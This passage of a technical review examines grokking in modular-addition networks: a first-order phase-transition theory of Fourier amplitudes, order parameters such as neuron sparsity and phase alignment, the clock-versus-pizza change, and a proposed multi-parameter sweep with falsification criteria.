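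The head-tail contrast also has a problem when networks use different algorithms or different numbers of frequencies. A circle takes up two directions, so three circles need six, and a head of five includes only one of the third circle's directions. The size of the effect depends on the shape each frequency forms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues showed that a frequency takes up two directions if its neurons form a disc and four if they form a torus. The table gives the contrast for frequencies of equal strength that together hold 98% of the variance in 128 dimensions, with the remaining variance spread evenly.

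| Frequencies | Contrast, circles or discs | Contrast, tori |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −1.1 |

All eight networks are equally ordered in that each frequency is perfectly clean. Their contrasts still differ by up to 5 because the measure depends on both the presence of structure and its dimension. A change from discs to tori could therefore look like a loss of order. Even if no runs memorise, seeds that settle on two, three or four frequencies could add to the fluctuations or form separate groups.

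The size of the effect on the published sweeps is uncertain. Bi and colleagues describe the contrast as positive, so the top five directions must have held more than half the variance, which rules out the negative entries. The later layers of transformers also mostly form discs or circles, so the number of frequencies is probably the larger concern. Reporting that number for each run would resolve the uncertainty.

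### A first-order theory

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a phase transition in the Fourier amplitudes. It analyzes the network that Gromov solved by hand, which has squared activations and separate weights for a and b. It assumes that the network trains with weight decay and random noise until the probability distribution of its weights stops changing. The control parameter is the noise variance σ², and lowering it has much the same effect as adding training data.

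The order parameters are the squared amplitudes |w_k|² and |v_k|² of one neuron's weights for a and b at frequency k. The two are equal in every stable state, so call both x. Apart from a constant, the negative log-probability of x is

p [x − u r² x² + (γ/3) x³]

The first term comes from weight decay. The second favours waves that reduce the network's remaining error r, which is 1 when the network has learned nothing. The second term's strength u increases as the noise falls. The third is an extra penalty that stops the weights from growing without limit.

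With high noise, the lowest point is x = 0. As the noise falls, a second valley forms at a large amplitude. The two are equally deep when u r² = 2√(γ/3), where the expression becomes

p x (1 − x√(γ/3))²

This expression is zero at x = 0 and x = √(3/γ) and positive in between, so a neuron's amplitude jumps from one minimum to the other instead of growing gradually from zero. The transition is therefore first-order.

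Only some of the neurons jump at first. Their jumps reduce the error r, which weakens the pull on the others, so just enough neurons jump to keep the valleys equally deep. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to water droplets in vapour. For p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, they calculate that it begins at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and that the error falls by about 30% in between. Although each neuron jumps, the error changes continuously, and its slope changes abruptly at each end of the mixed phase.

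In their sweeps, Bi and colleagues looked for two groups of runs, but the theory predicts two groups of neurons inside each network. If every run had the same share of ordered neurons, the values across seeds would have a single peak even in a first-order transition. A histogram of neuron amplitudes would be a better test. The theory's limit also requires the number of neurons to grow as the fourth power of p, but the transformers in the sweeps all had the same width, so they don't approach that limit.

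The theory has gaps as well. It averages over the whole addition table, so there are no unseen pairs and no delay between fitting and generalising. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations for modular addition numerically but did not train networks on that task. They trained networks on a cubic polynomial instead, and there the transition did sharpen with size. The theory also makes the strong assumption that training reaches equilibrium. With their parameters for modular addition, the ridge between the valleys is about 10,000 units of log-probability high, so noise alone would almost never carry a neuron with small initial weights across it.

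The solution is clock-like. The probability depends only on the amplitudes, so the phases for a and b are independent and uniform, and the phase alignment ρ is 0. The average output is a multiple of the correct answer table, so the logits depend only on a + b − c. The derivation assumes that a and b can be shifted separately, which is not true when both inputs share one set of weights. A pizza-like network with shared weights would need a new calculation, and its transition might be of a different type.

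A jump in amplitude doesn't guarantee sparse neurons either. Rubin and colleagues choose the extra penalty so that the frequencies don't interact, so below the mixed phase every neuron has a large amplitude at all 200 frequencies. Its IPR is 1/200, lower than for random weights. They also considered a more natural penalty, the sum of the weights' sixth powers, and found qualitatively similar results using a further approximation. At equal variance, that penalty is about six times as large for a neuron with many frequencies as for a pure wave, so it would favour the single-frequency neurons that real training produces.

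### Transitions in other quantities

Other work finds critical behaviour with different control parameters, so the results can't be compared directly. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) derives exact critical exponents for two solvable models. The rules it studies are local, so each output depends only on nearby inputs, unlike in modular addition.

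In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks of Gromov's design at p = 97. They used the sum of the squared weights as the order parameter and training time as the control parameter. Fluctuations between runs peaked at epoch 118, but average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145. Two methods of estimating critical exponents agreed within 1 to 10%. All 30 runs generalised, so these results describe how networks pass through the change, not where training succeeds or fails. The sum of the squared weights also contains no information about the weights' frequencies or phases, and it is nonzero on both sides of the change, as Chen and colleagues point out.

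*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports that a quantity D drops below 1 at the moment of grokking, for both p = 47 and p = 59. Runs that never generalised diverged from the others 100 to 200 epochs before grokking, which makes D a candidate warning signal. But two moduli that differ by only about a quarter are not enough to establish a trend with size.

### The change along the attention rate

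Zhong and colleagues describe the change from pizza to clock both as a sharp phase transition and as a continuous phase change. In physics, a continuous transition can still have an exact critical point, but their sweep of attention rates isn't enough to tell whether this one does, because all the networks had p = 59 and there is no trend with size to examine. Network width did vary, but it shifts the boundary between the algorithms, so it acts more like a second control parameter than a size.

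The sampling also limits the test, because each run had its own randomly drawn attention rate and no two runs repeated the same rate with different seeds. Estimating the variance between runs or the Binder cumulant requires such repeats. Grouping runs with similar attention rates would give rough values, but the trend with attention rate within each group would inflate the variance.

The phase alignment ρ and the sum share are the natural candidates for locating this change. Test accuracy can't locate it because both kinds of network give correct answers. Neuron sparsity probably can't either, since it is the same for both in the ideal case.

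### A test with two parameters

A combined test can follow three lines through the space of settings:

- Vary the training fraction at an attention rate of 0.
- Vary the training fraction at an attention rate of 1.
- Vary the attention rate with 80% of the table for training.

The test should use five primes, with the largest at least four times the smallest. With ten settings on each line and 50 seeds per setting, this takes 7,500 runs, slightly more than the main addition sweep of Bi and colleagues. They report that 50 seeds take two to four hours on one A100 GPU, so the total would be roughly 300 to 600 hours with their network.

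The measurements for every run should include the power-weighted neuron IPR, rescaled so that random weights give 0 and a pure wave gives 1, and the number of key frequencies, which affects other measures. For runs that have learned the table, they should also include ρ and the sum share at each frequency. The released clock has a disc in its first layer, so ρ may stay near 1 along the whole attention line while the logits change, and tracking ρ alone would then miss the change.

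As a cross-check, Sager and colleagues fit clock-like waves to the logits, then add pizza-like terms and measure how much more variance the fit explains. The gain is 0.19 for an exact pizza algorithm and about 0.001 for noise. In their trained networks, it never exceeded 0.0012, whichever learning rule they used.

Several precautions apply near a threshold:

- **Separate the data from the seed.** Bi and colleagues gave all 50 seeds of a condition the same training pairs, so an unusual selection would shift all of them together. Chen and colleagues changed the pairs and the initial weights at once. Five selections with ten seeds each would separate the two sources of variation.
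- **Fix the numerics.** *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied a network with 12,000 parameters and found that tiny rounding differences decided whether a sixth of the seeds generalised. The overall success rate stayed flat. It recommends comparing rates over many seeds, using the same seeds in each condition, and reporting the device and thread count.
- **Approach from both sides.** Train a network at a high training fraction, then lower the fraction in small steps and continue training. Do the reverse from a low fraction, and repeat both along the attention line. In a first-order transition, the network should change at different points in the two directions. Slow training can produce the same gap, so check whether it survives with more steps and at larger p.

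The test can then fail in specific ways:

| Claim | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Neuron sparsity is an order parameter for generalisation | It rises as far in networks trained on random labels, or its curves don't steepen with p |
| The change with training fraction is a transition | The width of the rise stops shrinking as p grows, or the Binder crossings keep drifting |
| That transition is first-order | At large p, neither runs nor neurons form two groups, and the direction of approach makes no difference |
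| Sparsity is the same for both algorithms | At equal frequency counts, it changes along the attention line by more than the spread between seeds |
| Clock and pizza are separated by a transition | The sum share changes equally gradually at every p |
| Phase alignment causes the change in the logits | The sum share changes while ρ stays the same |
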